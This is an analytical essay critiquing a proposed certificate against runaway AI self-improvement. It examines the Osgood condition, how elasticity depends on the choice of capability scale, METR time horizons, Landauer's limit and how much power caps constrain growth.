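The most lenient version counts a failure to detect acceleration as half of a proof, so it would pass a system whose best estimate is already in the singular range.

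Another version of the hypothesis concerns only the limit of p_tot as capability goes to infinity. That limit is 1 for the growth rate I (log I)², yet capability still blows up in finite time. The Osgood condition on Φ would identify this case if the operator knew Φ at every capability level.

If the inequality holds at every level, with a suitable Φ and an a(t) whose integral is finite over every finite period, capability can't blow up, whatever the value of p_tot. The certificate therefore doesn't need the elasticity, though the elasticity may still be useful as a warning sign.

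### What the operator has to assume

Jafari and colleagues make many assumptions, spread throughout the paper, though they describe their approach as free of "unverifiable assumptions".

| Assumption | Needed for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts and scoring stay frozen, and losses stay above zero | Capability measure | Models solve the tests, or the tests leak into training data |
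| Tasks outside the benchmark would add no information | Capability measure | AI acquires a kind of skill that the benchmark omits |
| Elasticities do not depend on the scale or weights chosen for capability | Elasticity total | Another scale gives another answer |
| Capability and resources change smoothly, and their present values determine what follows | Both conditions | Breakthroughs arrive suddenly or at random |
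| Extra resources never slow progress by more than a bounded amount | Comparisons between systems | Congestion gets worse without limit |
| The rate splits into Φ(I) × Z, and Φ does not change over time | Both conditions | A new research method changes Φ |
| Effort is a product of powers of its inputs | Elasticity total | One scarce input blocks the rest |
| Φ and η behave like power laws at high capability, with the exponents measured today | Elasticity total | Feedback strengthens above today's level |
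| Loss falls as a power of effort | Elasticity total | The learning curve bends |
| Each processed bit adds at most a fixed σ | Resource ceiling | Algorithms improve |
| All improvement passes through the machines in the log | Resource ceiling | Rented machines or outside researchers contribute |
| Power and bandwidth stay finite, and temperature stays above a minimum | Resource ceiling | The operator keeps building |
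| Φ meets the Osgood condition at all higher levels | Upper bound | Φ grows faster than the data suggested |
| Finance, supply and installation costs restrain capital | Economic results | Profits rise with capability |
| Measurement errors average out to zero | All estimates | Companies report selectively |

Several of these are reasonable for one data centre over a few months. The assumption about the log is less safe than it looks, because laboratories learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows how this can matter for amplification, which is a weaker property than a singularity. If a capability gain at either of two isolated laboratories reproduces only 60% of itself in each development cycle, it dies out. But if each laboratory also picks up 60% of the other's gain, the gains grow by 20% a cycle, and measuring either laboratory's own feedback would not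 reveal this growth.

### A blow-up date in the past

The scheme uses the lower-bound theorem to raise an alarm. In the earlier example, with a start at 1, a threshold of 2 and the growth law I², the theorem's threshold version wrongly gave a latest blow-up time of −0.5. A quantity growing at exactly I² takes 0.5 units of time to climb from 1 to 2. The formula gives the negative of that time instead of the time it takes to go from the threshold to infinity.

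The proof has a different fault. Jafari and colleagues compare capability with a curve that starts at the threshold, and find that the curve blows up after 0.5 units. But capability starts below that curve and could stay below it.

Capability that starts below the theorem's threshold may not grow at all. *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (León, Peralta Hernández and Villa-Morales, 2013) gives an example that serves as a counterexample here. In differential form, the equation is dI/dt = I² − 1, starting at I = 1. Above the threshold of 2, the rate is always at least 0.75 × I², as the theorem requires. But at 1 the rate is zero, so capability stays there forever.

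The result would hold if capability grew at a speed of at least m while below the threshold I₁. Capability would then reach I₁ within a time (I₁ − I₀)/m and blow up within a further I₁^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)). If m is 0.25 in the example, the blow-up occurs no later than 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. Li and colleagues give the same formula for the second interval, in different notation, for a power law that holds from the start. They do not cite Jafari and colleagues.

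### Infinite money and finite capability

In the worked case, capital K grows at a rate of rK^ζ minus depreciation, with ζ above 1, so it becomes infinite by some date T. Capital pays for compute, which drives capability, and this gives the lower bound dI/dt ≥ a(t)Φ(I). Here a(t) is a constant times K^α, and it is the least that resources contribute, not a ceiling. Jafari and colleagues state that the integral of a(t) up to T is infinite. They then conclude (Result A2) that if Φ(I) = I^p with p ≤ 1, capability may outgrow every exponential but remains non-singular.

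Their own inequality contradicts this. Dividing by Φ(I) and adding up over time gives

∫ ds / Φ(s), from I(0) to I(t) ≥ ∫ a(s) ds, from 0 to t

The right side goes to infinity as t approaches T, so the left side must too. It can't do so while capability is finite, so capability blows up by T at the latest.

For example, let ζ = 2 and a(t) = K. Ignoring depreciation, K = 1/(1 − t). If the bound holds with equality and capability starts at 1, the equation has simple solutions for three values of p.

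| Time t | Capability if p = 1 | Capability if p = 0.5 | Capability if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.999999 | 1 million | 62.5 | 14.8 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

When p = 0, capability does not affect its own growth, but the infinite supply of money still makes it grow, very slowly, to infinity.

Bihari's inequality turns an upper bound on the rate into an upper bound on capability, so it can't show that a blow-up occurs, as Jafari and colleagues observe in justifying Result A2. But the worked case contains only a lower bound on the rate, so the inequality can't rule out a blow-up either. Their Theorem 3, the general result on resource ceilings, doesn't help because it requires a resource term with a finite integral up to every date. León and colleagues impose a similar condition in their version of the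 Osgood test by taking a(t) to be continuous, and therefore finite, at every positive time.

The infinite integral also requires α to be at least ζ − 1, a condition the paper omits. If α is 0.5 and ζ is 2, then a(t) is 1/√(1 − t), whose integral up to t = 1 is only 2. With p = 1 and equality in the bound, capability is about 7.4 at t = 1, but its rate of increase goes to infinity. Jafari and colleagues count this as a singularity because their definition includes a rate that becomes infinite while capability is still finite. Result A2 is therefore wrong by their definition whenever α is positive, whether or not the integral is infinite.

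Result A1, the companion result for p above 1, requires the same condition. Its conclusion is that capability blows up by T, but with α = 0.5, ζ = 2, p = 2 and a starting capability of 0.1, capability has reached only 0.125 when capital becomes infinite.

Elsewhere in the paper, Jafari and colleagues argue that borrowing limits and rising costs keep capital growth at most exponential, which would exclude the worked case. Their argument bounds profit by a function of capital alone, although in their model output may also rise with capability. Profit proportional to capability times capital would satisfy their condition, because it is linear in capital at any fixed capability. But if all profit were reinvested, and capability started equal to capital and grew at the same rate, both would follow dK/dt = K², which diverges in finite time. The financial limit therefore holds only if more capable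 AI doesn't keep raising the return on capital.

### A bound fitted to its own data

To check dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × a(t), an operator needs a formula for Φ. Jafari and colleagues get one by dividing each measured rate of improvement by the resource ceiling and fitting a local regression of the result on capability. They then test whether the same measurements lie below the fitted curve. If the fitted Φ also meets the Osgood condition, they write, the data imply that growth is non-singular under the observed constraints.

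A regression estimates an average, and measurements fall on both sides of it. The following invented data, in which a(t) is always 1, illustrate the difficulty.

| Capability | Measured rate | Best straight line, Φ = I | Alternative, Φ = 1 + 0.2 × I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 4.2 |

The least-squares line is exactly Φ = I, which meets the Osgood condition. Two of the four measurements lie above it, so it isn't an upper bound even on the data used to fit it. A more flexible regression could pass through all four points, but the inequality would then hold with equality at each point only because the operator had chosen Φ to make it hold.

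The alternative curve passes through all four points, and if it is the true law, capability reaches infinity 1.14 units of time after the last measurement. Raising the line to 1.3 × I would put it above every measurement and still satisfy the Osgood condition, but the alternative curve overtakes it at a capability of about 5.6. A local regression doesn't constrain the curve at levels that high, so whether the integral is finite depends on how we assume the curve continues.

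Because Φ is fitted to the data, the test also can't detect a wrong σ, however large the error. If the operator sets σ to half its true value, the ceiling a(t) is halved, every ratio of improvement to ceiling doubles, and the fitted Φ doubles too, so the product Φ(I) × a(t) is unchanged. In a facility whose power and bandwidth never change, the physical ceiling cancels completely, and the test reduces to a regression of the rate of improvement on capability.

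An operator could avoid the circularity by choosing Φ before seeing the data, or by fitting it to one period and testing it on another, with a margin for noise. Growth could then fail the test, at least over the range of capability that the test covers.

### The theorems that survive

Both of the paper's upper-bound theorems are correct as statements about capability going to infinity. Theorem 2 requires a(t) to stay bounded over every finite period, while Theorem 3 requires only that a(t) have a finite integral. The lower-bound theorem is also correct if capability starts at or above the threshold. None of this mathematics is new. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) traces the basic test to an 1898 paper by Osgood. Jafari and colleagues contribute the connection between this mathematics and quantities that a data centre can log.

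The two upper-bound theorems rule out different things. Theorem 3 allows a(t) to rise to infinity at a finite date if its integral stays finite, so capability can stay finite while its rate of increase becomes infinite. To rule out a singularity under the broader definition, the operator needs Theorem 2, with a φ that is finite at every level. A fixed cap on power and bandwidth meets Theorem 2's condition on a(t), again if σ is fixed.

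Neither theorem implies that capability stays below a fixed level. A capability with a maximum speed of 1 can follow 1 + t, which is finite at every time but eventually passes any fixed level. This is a counterexample to a later theorem on safety controls, in which Jafari and colleagues claim that capability stays bounded if its maximum speed is bounded.

To use either theorem, an operator has to justify a particular Φ at levels of capability that no system has reached. Φ describes what a more capable AI would achieve with its machines, so records of the machines' power and bandwidth aren't enough to justify it. The operator would need a theory of why research gets harder as AI improves, which the paper doesn't contain. The paper assumes that Φ follows a power law at high capability and takes the exponent from today's data.

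## Does the verdict depend on how capability is measured?

An elasticity estimated from today's data depends on the scale used to measure capability as well as on the AI. Capability measures based on benchmark loss include the ratio of the old loss to the new one, the logarithm of that ratio, and the drop in loss in points. All three rank systems in the same order, but one can give a feedback elasticity p above 1 while another gives p below 1.

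### One history, several elasticities

The earlier growth law dI/dt = I², starting at I = 1, has the hyperbola I = 1/(1 − t) as its solution. Measured in I, the elasticity p is 2 throughout. If the same growth is recorded as J = log I, the chain rule gives dJ/dt = (1/I) × dI/dt = I = e^J. The logarithm of this rate is J, so a 1% rise in J raises the rate by about J%. The elasticity on the new scale is therefore J, which starts at zero and reaches 1 only when I reaches 2.72, at t = 0.63.

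An operator using the logarithmic scale would therefore measure p as below 1 for the first 63% of the time to the singularity. This fraction is the same for every law I^p with p above 1 and a start at 1, although the capability reached by then depends on p. For I^1.1, the exponent measured on the logarithmic scale first exceeds 1 at a capability of about 22,000.

Adding a constant to the measure also changes p. If I grows as e^t, p is 1 for I but 1 + c/I for I + c. Adding 1 makes p equal to 2 at the start, when I is 1, and 1.1 when I is 10. Subtracting 0.5 makes it 0.5 at the start and 0.95 when I is 10, even though the growth is exponential in all three cases.

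The table applies both changes to the hyperbola.

| Time t | I | p measured in I | p measured in I − 1 | p measured in log I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 1.98 | 4.61 |

Jafari and colleagues claim in their Proposition 1 that elasticities stay the same under any choice of benchmark weights and any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual losses. The table contains a counterexample. Suppose a benchmark has one task, whose loss starts at 1 and falls in a straight line, L = 1 − t. Their formula gives a capability of log(1/L), the scale in the last column. Replacing each loss L with e^(−1/L) keeps all losses in the same order, but the formula then gives 1/L − 1, the scale in the second-to-last column. At t = 0.6 the elasticity is 0.92 on the log(1/L) scale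 and 1.2 on the 1/L − 1 scale, so the elasticity test would pass the system on one scale and fail it on the other. The loss is still 0.4 at that point, so a floor of 0.3, for example, would not change the result.

The elasticity of a benchmark that combines several tasks also depends on how the tasks are weighted. For example, if log(L_ref/L) grows as t on one task and as t² on another, the tasks have elasticities of 0 and 0.5 when scored separately.

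The proposition is right that adding a constant to the measure, or multiplying it by a positive one, can neither create nor remove a blow-up. Multiplication also leaves p unchanged, but adding a constant can change it, so it is a mistake to infer that p is unaffected too. This matters in practice because the scheme sets capability to zero on a reference date, and any smooth growth with a positive rate has an elasticity of zero when its measure passes through zero. Moving the reference date therefore changes the reading on every later date.

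Jafari and colleagues also switch scales within the paper. They tell readers to estimate capability from published training reports using an increasing function of the fall in loss, L_ref − L, instead of the logarithm of a ratio. If that function is the fall itself, capability in the one-task example equals t, and p is 0 throughout. They also recommend computing p on two separate families of benchmarks and investigating any disagreement. This could reveal an unrepresentative choice of tasks, but two families scored on the same logarithmic scale could agree and both be misleading.

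Raising a capability measure to a positive power changes the elasticity p but not the verdict. If I^k replaces I, the elasticity becomes 1 + (p − 1)/k, which stays on the same side of 1. Squaring the measure turns a p of 2 into 1.5, and taking the square root turns it into 3. So the margin by which a system passes or fails has no meaning until someone justifies the scale.

### The fact that survives a change of scale

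Whether a singularity occurs depends much less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. For example, I, log I and I + 1 are all similar. If a measure reaches infinity at a finite date, every similar measure reaches it on the same date.

The integral that distinguishes singular from non-singular growth is an amount of time, and relabelling the levels of capability doesn't change how long it takes to pass through them. Under the law dI/dt = I², the time to go from I = 1 to infinity is the integral of 1/I² over that range, which is 1. Measured in J = ln I, it is the integral of e^(−J) from 0 to infinity, which is also 1.

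Ord concludes that analysts needn't worry much about whether to use a measure or its logarithm, because the boundary between singular and non-singular laws is in the same place on both scales. This holds for a law's behavior as capability goes to infinity, but the choice can matter a great deal at levels AI has already reached, and neither scale is always better.

With capability measured as J = log I, the singular law I (log I)² becomes J². Its elasticity is then a constant 2, whereas in I it falls towards 1 and looks borderline. The non-singular law I log I becomes ordinary exponential growth, with an elasticity of exactly 1. (The label "super-exponential", unlike "singular", therefore depends on the scale, as Ord also points out.) The logarithm makes these two laws easier to tell apart, but it makes the singularity in I^1.001 harder to see. The elasticity of that law is 1.001 in I, but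 in log I it stays below 1 until capability reaches about 10^434.

An analyst can get almost any elasticity out of a finite record by choosing the scale. Suppose capability has risen steadily for ten years. If the analyst labels each level with the number of years it took to reach, capability rises by one unit a year, so p is 0. Labeling the same levels with 1/(11 − years) makes p equal 2. The analyst can extend either scale above the highest level reached so far so that it rises to infinity along with the original measure, which makes it similar to the original in Ord's sense. Even perfect measurements can't decide between these scales, so the reason for preferring one has to come from outside the record.

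### A scale with a maximum

Ord's result doesn't cover a pair of measures if one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Jafari and colleagues' capability scale has a maximum because they assume floors below which loss can't fall. With a starting loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.6, for example, the maximum is log(2.0/1.6), or about 0.22.

The floor rules out infinite capability but not an infinite *rate* of change, which Jafari and colleagues also count as a singularity. Suppose the loss is L = 1.6 + 0.4 × √(1 − t). It starts at 2.0 and is falling infinitely fast when it reaches the floor at t = 1, so capability reaches 0.22 with an infinite slope. But the square of the excess loss, (L − 1.6)², falls from 0.16 to zero in a straight line. Changing the scale can create or remove an infinite slope, even when both scales give the same rankings. This makes Jafari and colleagues' broader definition of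 a singularity harder to use than the ordinary one, because it depends on the choice of scale that Ord's result lets us ignore.

Capability can also approach a maximum on one scale while going to infinity on another. When the loss in this example falls to 1.604, the model is nearly perfect on a fixed test. Its capability on the paper's scale is 0.221 out of a possible 0.223, so progress looks nearly finished. Measured as the logarithm of 0.4/(L − 1.6), its capability is 4.6 and will go to infinity as the loss approaches the floor.

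### When infinity only means perfection

Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contains one singularity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates. They call this a coordinate singularity. No change of coordinates removes the one at the centre, which they call an essential singularity.

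Ord applies the distinction to AI using mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose an AI agent makes one serious mistake per hour of work, and its developers reduce that rate by 0.1 mistakes per hour every year. The mean time between failures is 2 hours after five years, 10 hours after nine years and infinite after ten. This is the hyperbola again, but it results only from the failure rate falling steadily to zero. Perfect reliability on a well-defined set of tasks may be rare, but it is physically and logically possible.

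An infinite value doesn't always mean that a model has broken down. With a measure such as mean time between failures, a finite-time singularity could really happen and might not matter much. It could happen even when the feedback loop has a minimum generation time. The theorem that rules out a singularity in that case assumes that each round adds a finite amount to capability, but a single round that removes the last source of error makes the mean time between failures infinite.

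The point applies to the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives an AI agent an even chance of success, with length measured by how long a human expert takes to complete the task. The horizon therefore does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

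To estimate a horizon, METR runs an agent several times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) models the chance of success on a task of length m as

σ(β × (log h − log m))

where h is the 50% horizon, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + m). An agent with a horizon of two hours then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. As h goes to infinity with β fixed, the chance of success goes to 100% for tasks of every length.

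A simpler model connects the horizon to failure times even more closely. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes Ord's analysis, which assumes that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal error per unit of human working time. The 50% horizon is then 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so if one goes to infinity, the other does too. Rein says METR found that the logistic curve fit better, though he thinks the simpler model is still worth taking seriously.

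A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind METR uses, however long they are. Ord notes that such a system could still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Another system could also be far more capable, by doing harder work of the same kind with much less computation. He also doesn't expect a rising horizon by itself to drive generation times rapidly towards zero, because the horizon is a duration, not a speed.

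In practice, METR's measurements become unreliable long before a reading could approach infinity, because it has too few long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, and found models weaker at judgement than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents that update and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

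Computing efficiency could also reach a singularity while general capability plateaus. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check the answer. Ord suggests that an AI with unlimited computing might solve many such problems and still fall short of human performance on tasks with no clear way to score the output.

### Does general capability have a natural scale?

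These difficulties would shrink if general capability had a natural scale, as length and mass do, but there is a good argument that it doesn't. Tests can show that one system is better than another, and enough tests might produce an order that everyone accepts. But any increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order, so the order alone can't determine an elasticity. An elasticity is calculated from percentage changes, which depend on where zero is and on whether a unit means the same thing at every level.

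The percentage by which a quantity rises depends on where its scale puts zero. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% rise on the Celsius scale, a 36% rise in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68 degrees), and about a 3.5% rise on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. If AI capability has no counterpart to absolute zero, there may be no fact of the matter about whether p is above or below 1.

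Even two well-understood scales can give different but correct descriptions of the same progress. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure, playing strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and each 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A chess program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly on the Elo scale, with an elasticity of 0. Its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year, which is exponential growth with an elasticity of 1.

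Human working time has a clear zero and a familiar unit, but it captures only part of what makes a task hard. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, says that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do so than people take to multiply two-digit numbers by hand, so the two tasks are equally difficult when measured in minutes. Rein replies that METR is deliberately trying to factor out expertise, because AI models often have plenty of it and still fail at long sequences of actions. This is a good reason to measure time, but it doesn't justify treating the result as general capability.

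The best reply to the sceptical argument is that people can arrive at a natural scale by developing a theory after they start measuring. Filan recounts the early history of thermometers from the book *Inventing Temperature*. Thermometer makers needed something that was always equally hot, but they couldn't confirm that anything was without a thermometer. Some proposed the hottest day of summer. They eventually found that the temperature of the vapour above boiling water was much steadier than that of the water, and thermodynamics later supplied the absolute zero. Nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence, but the history shows that crude and partly circular measurements can still lead to a natural scale.

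For runaway growth, we can choose the measure by its role in the feedback loop and use the amount of research work that AI can do. Zero then means no AI research at all, and doubling has a definite meaning, such as when better software lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. An elasticity above 1 means that doubling this workforce more than doubles the rate at which it grows. The value of p still depends on the scale, but we have a reason to use the size of the workforce rather than its logarithm, because the workforce is what does the research.

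The answer works best when the new researchers are copies of the old ones or faster versions of them. If they are also smarter, someone has to decide how many older models one new model is worth. That number will differ from task to task, and no number of copies is enough if the task is a proof that the older model would never find.

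## Do limits on power and hardware rule out runaway growth?

Unlike general capability, electrical power has a natural scale, because everyone agrees on what zero watts and a doubling of watts mean. Physics also limits how much computing a watt can support. A certificate based on power alone would avoid disputes about scale, and Jafari and colleagues say they show "when these limits alone guarantee no runaway". But today's machines operate far below the physical limits, and we can't tell from a cap on power whether a growth law is singular.

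### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves it in the same state whichever one it was in before. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. At absolute temperature T, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is

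1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

A gigawatt is a billion joules per second, so it can pay for at most 3.5 × 10^29 erasures per second.

Losses lower this figure, but not by much. If 90% of a site's power reaches the equipment, cooling takes a fifth of that, and half of the remainder does useful switching, the limit falls to about 1.3 × 10^29. Colder chips don't help, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy they saved.

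The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre in late November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and chips equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can carry out about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so the whole site could manage about 3 × 10^21. At Landauer's limit, the same power would allow 4.3 × 10^29 bit erasures a second, or about 150 million for every operation.

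How much more efficient chips can become depends on how many bits a circuit has to erase per operation, which varies with its design. Chips could become about 1.5 million times more efficient before reaching the limit if a circuit has to erase 100 bits per operation, or about 150,000 times if it has to erase 1,000. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, chips would reach the limit in about 42 years in the first case and 35 in the second.

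Even this isn't an absolute limit on computing, because Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, and a computer whose every step can be undone need not erase anything. Jafari and colleagues also mention Bremermann's limit on how fast a system with a given amount of energy can process information, but they give no value for its constant. The usual value is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. That is 4 × 10^20 times the number of erasures a gigawatt can power each second, so the limit doesn't constrain any machine that people know how to build.

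### What a power cap does in the equations

In the certificate, power helps to set the resource ceiling a(t), which multiplies the capability factor Φ(I). Suppose that a system always improves as fast as its ceiling allows, that the ceiling is proportional to power, and that Φ(I) = I^1.2. Then

dI/dt = a × I^1.2

If a is constant and capability I starts at 1, the solution is I = (1 − 0.2at)^(−5), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(0.2a). With a = 0.5 per year, this takes 10 years. Halving the power halves a, which delays the blow-up to 20 years.

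| Year | Φ = I^1.2, full power | Φ = I^1.2, half power | Φ = I, full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 20 | 90 |
| 10 | infinite | 32 | 148 |
| 18 | – | 100,000 | 8,103 |
| 20 | – | infinite | 22,026 |

A power meter would give a constant reading in all three cases. Speed is also a poor guide to the danger, because the half-power system is on course for a singularity but stays behind the exponential one for almost 16 years.

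Jafari and colleagues conclude that if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to capability, a singularity is impossible under any admissible power policy. This is correct if σ, their constant for the largest capability gain per bit, is fixed. It holds whether power is capped at one megawatt or at the Sun's entire output. If Φ = I^1.2, however, no constant cap above zero prevents a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on Φ, which power meters don't measure, and the size of the cap affects only the date.

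Continually reducing the power can prevent this blow-up if the integral of a(t) over all time is no more than 5. If a(t) starts at 0.5 per year, power would have to halve at least every 6.9 years, forever. If it halved every six years, capability would still grow to about 23,000 times its starting value before leveling off.

A single cut in power delays the blow-up by much less when power is growing. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and doubles every ten months. The blow-up then comes after 2.7 years, and halving the power at the start, without changing its later growth rate, postpones it by only about nine months. A delay of nine months or ten years may be very valuable to people who need time to respond, but it doesn't prove that growth is non-singular.

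### Capability per joule

The rate of improvement equals the power used, in joules per second, times the capability gained per joule. A meter records the power. The capability gained per joule equals the operations the hardware performs per joule times the capability the software gains per operation. Jafari and colleagues represent both of these factors with σ, but they don't assign it a value.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that software and hardware advances have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year in recent years. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, everything else, such as better algorithms, smaller models and fuller use of the chips, contributed a factor of about seven. Over three years at these rates, hardware would contribute a factor of 2.7 and the rest a factor of more than 300.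 This division is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same machines and tasks, but it suggests that most of the gain came from sources other than more efficient chips.

The IEA's figure still isn't the one a certificate needs, because it concerns the energy required to *perform* a task, while σ concerns the energy required to *improve* the AI. The mix of tasks is also changing. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as producing simple text. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the energy needed to train and run a model of a given capability is falling rapidly, but that much larger models have more than offset the savings. Total power can therefore rise steeply while the energy needed for any fixed achievement falls.

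The gain from a better algorithm can also vary with scale. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's loss falls as C^(−0.05) with an old algorithm and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is training compute relative to some small experiment. To match the new algorithm at C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much compute. That factor is 1 in the small experiment, 10 at 100,000 times its compute, and 100 at ten billion times. When gains vary like this, an estimate of algorithmic progress is of little use unless it states the scale it applies to.

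Some algorithmic progress appears only in large training runs. A power cap that keeps runs small would therefore hold back that progress too, which makes the cap more effective than the simple equation implies. Where power is growing, the efficiency gain from an old idea keeps rising with scale, and an analyst could mistake this rise for AI improving its own algorithms.

Measuring a company's power use also doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models as on final training runs. They also use compute to serve customers. A laboratory that raised the share of its computing devoted to research from 25% to 75% would triple its research computing with no change in its total power use.

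### Three feedback loops and the data that show them

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the programs that surround a model. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and make more chips.

| Feedback loop | Electrical power | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
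|---|---|---|---|
| Software | can stay constant | can stay constant | can stay constant |
| Chip technology | can stay constant | rises | rises |
| Chip production | rises | rises | can stay constant |

The software loop can therefore run without changing power or raw throughput. It might show up if the operator measured throughput in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, which Jafari and colleagues also allow. An algorithm that needs half as many operations per token doubles tokens per second on the same machines, while raw throughput stays the same. But switching to a smaller, less capable model also raises tokens per second, so a rise alone isn't evidence of better software.

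The public data on the two hardware loops are fairly good. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track the largest sites, and the IEA estimates electricity use worldwide.

| Series | Growth in a year | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold (doubles in 7 months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3-fold (doubles in 10 months) | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
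| Power needed to train a leading model | 2-fold | as of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 1.5-fold | 2025 | IEA |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 1.17-fold | 2025 | IEA |

If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, as in the top two rows, computing per unit of power grows by about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate figure of 40% for hardware efficiency. The largest site had about 100,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity in September 2024, when Colossus 1 took the lead, and the late-November 2026 figure for Colossus 2 implies a doubling time of 6.9 months. The growth of the largest site looks exponential so far, with no obvious acceleration, though two years of records is a short series.

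A single site's power capacity is a poor measure of its computing throughput. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has about 790. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

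An observer with exact figures for chip production still could not tell from them whether AI was driving it. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise 75% in 2026. Outside funding alone could produce a build-out this large, just as it can produce a high elasticity. To detect feedback, the observer would also need to know how much of the work AI did and how much slower it would have been without AI.

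### The case for physical limits

Physics does give good reasons to reject a literal infinity. A region of limited size and energy can store only a finite number of bits. A machine with N bits has at most 2^N possible states, so there is a best possible machine on any scale that gives each of them a finite score. This argument needs no estimate of Φ. (It doesn't cover measures such as mean time between failures.)

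AI also cannot escape these limits by acquiring resources ever faster. The solar system has only one star, and Ord points out that growth beyond it would be slow. Even at the speed of light, the volume AI could reach would grow only as the cube of time, so the resources within reach are finite on every date. This supports the certificate's assumption that a(t) has a finite integral.

The speed of light also limits the generation time. If every round of improvement requires a signal to cross a building 300 metres long, no round can take less than a microsecond. By Ord's theorem, this rules out a finite-time singularity if each round makes a finite improvement.

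If AI's power use kept growing at its present rate, it would reach physical limits within decades. Global AI data-centre capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it doubled every year, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth within 23 years. Practical difficulties start much sooner. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all US industry averaged in 2025. A leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by then, more than the 7 gigawatts of the largest US power plant, although companies could spread the run over several sites.

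Construction slows the hardware loops further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a data centre to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity. Smaller projects can be much quicker. For example, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The IEA also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. It projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. It thinks bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

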